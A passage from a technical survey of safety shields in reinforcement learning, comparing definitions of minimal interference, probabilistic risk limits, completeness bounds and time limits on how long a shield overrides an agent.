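- The average difference between the agent's action probabilities and the shield's should be small, weighted by a cost for each situation. This adapts the interference cost from the quantitative games of Avni and colleagues. They prove that it can be made as small as desired if the specification contains only liveness requirements.

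Settings with low interference also slow the agent's progress towards the goal. In grid worlds, a robot under stronger enforcement reached its goal region more often but collected less reward elsewhere.

A test with a simulated lunar lander shows that interfering only for safety can also be slow. Anand and colleagues trained a policy to land safely anywhere, then used shields to direct it to a randomly placed landing pad. They ran each version 200 times.

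| Shield | Landed on the pad | Average steps to land on it |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| safety only | 31% | 8,082 |
| safety and liveness | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield only prevented the lander from leaving the area or touching down beside the pad. The other shield also steered the lander towards the pad, so it intervened before any rule required it to, and the lander arrived sooner. Neither shield had a formal guarantee here, because both relied on a simple grid that ignores most of the lander's physics.

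For shields with absolute guarantees, the definition of minimum interference has hardly changed since 2017. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* requires that a shield never hinder a safe action. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) likewise has the shield allow every action in the maximally permissive winning strategy.

The definition becomes harder to apply when some risk is acceptable. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose probability of reaching a bad state within four steps must not exceed 10%. Action A is harmless, but taking the riskier action B more than once would exceed the limit. Suppose B has a 6% risk each time. A shield that checks only whether the limit is still achievable from the current state allows B every time, because the agent could choose A from then on. An agent that takes B four times has a total risk of 22%.

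A shield that tracks past risks would allow B once and then block it. This keeps the risk below the limit, but Könighofer and colleagues object that such shields tend to be too cautious and hard to compute, and that they penalize an agent for risks that turned out well. Könighofer and colleagues prefer the first shield and accept that it does not guarantee that the risk stays below the limit over the whole run.

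*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the overall limit and measures interference by its effect on the reward. Its shield turns the task into a new one in which every policy that depends only on the current state is safe. The best policy in the new task gets almost as much reward as the best safe policy in the original. The shield may therefore exclude many safe actions, as long as the agent loses little reward.

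*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead asks whether the shield leaves room for every safe policy, a property it calls completeness. The shield works with a computed upper bound on the risk in each state. If this bound is too high by at most b, the permitted risk is p and the computed risk at the start is r, the shield is complete up to an error of

b / (b + p − r).

The theorem requires r to be below p and makes an assumption about the model. With p = 0.1 and r = 0.05, the error is 17% for b = 0.01 and 2% for b = 0.001, so more precise computation reduces interference. With an exact bound, the error is zero.

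### Time limits that remain

None of these definitions limits how many steps in a row a shield may deviate. They compare the shield with the agent action by action or over a whole run, without treating recovery as a separate phase. This matters little for an agent that sees the true state, because a limit like the one from 2015 would hold automatically. But the definitions also apply to agents with memory or committed plans, and a shield that blocks only a few of their actions may still take a long time to return control.

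Some liveness shields do contain a time limit, but it restricts how long the agent may depart from the shield's plan. Ehlers gives the agent a counter that starts at some number n and falls by one each time the agent's choice differs from a winning strategy. At zero, the shield enforces the strategy until the agent reaches its goal, then resets the counter. The 2015 counter instead limits how long the shield may depart from the design.

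The shield of Anand and colleagues has a similar effect. Each time the agent passes up an action that would make progress, the shield raises that action's weight by γ, the enforcement strength. It also removes any action whose probability falls to a threshold θ or below. Suppose θ is 5% and the agent chooses between a progress action with a probability of 10% and another action with a probability of 90%. After c missed chances, the other action's probability is 0.9 / (1 + γc), so the shield removes it after 170 missed chances if γ = 0.1 and after 34 if γ = 0.5.

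*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses the recent bound most similar to k. Its shield lets the agent act only while a backup policy could, with high probability, return the system to a safe set within N steps. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. N limits the time to reach the safe set, but the shield can keep deviating from the agent's proposals for longer than N steps because the agent's next proposal there may again be too risky.

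The engineer can choose any N, and the safety proof still holds. A smaller N takes less computation but may make the shield intervene more often, because the backup has less time to return. Beyond a certain point, raising N makes no significant difference. The engineer can't choose k freely for a k-stabilizing shield, because the rule determines the smallest k that works and whether one exists.
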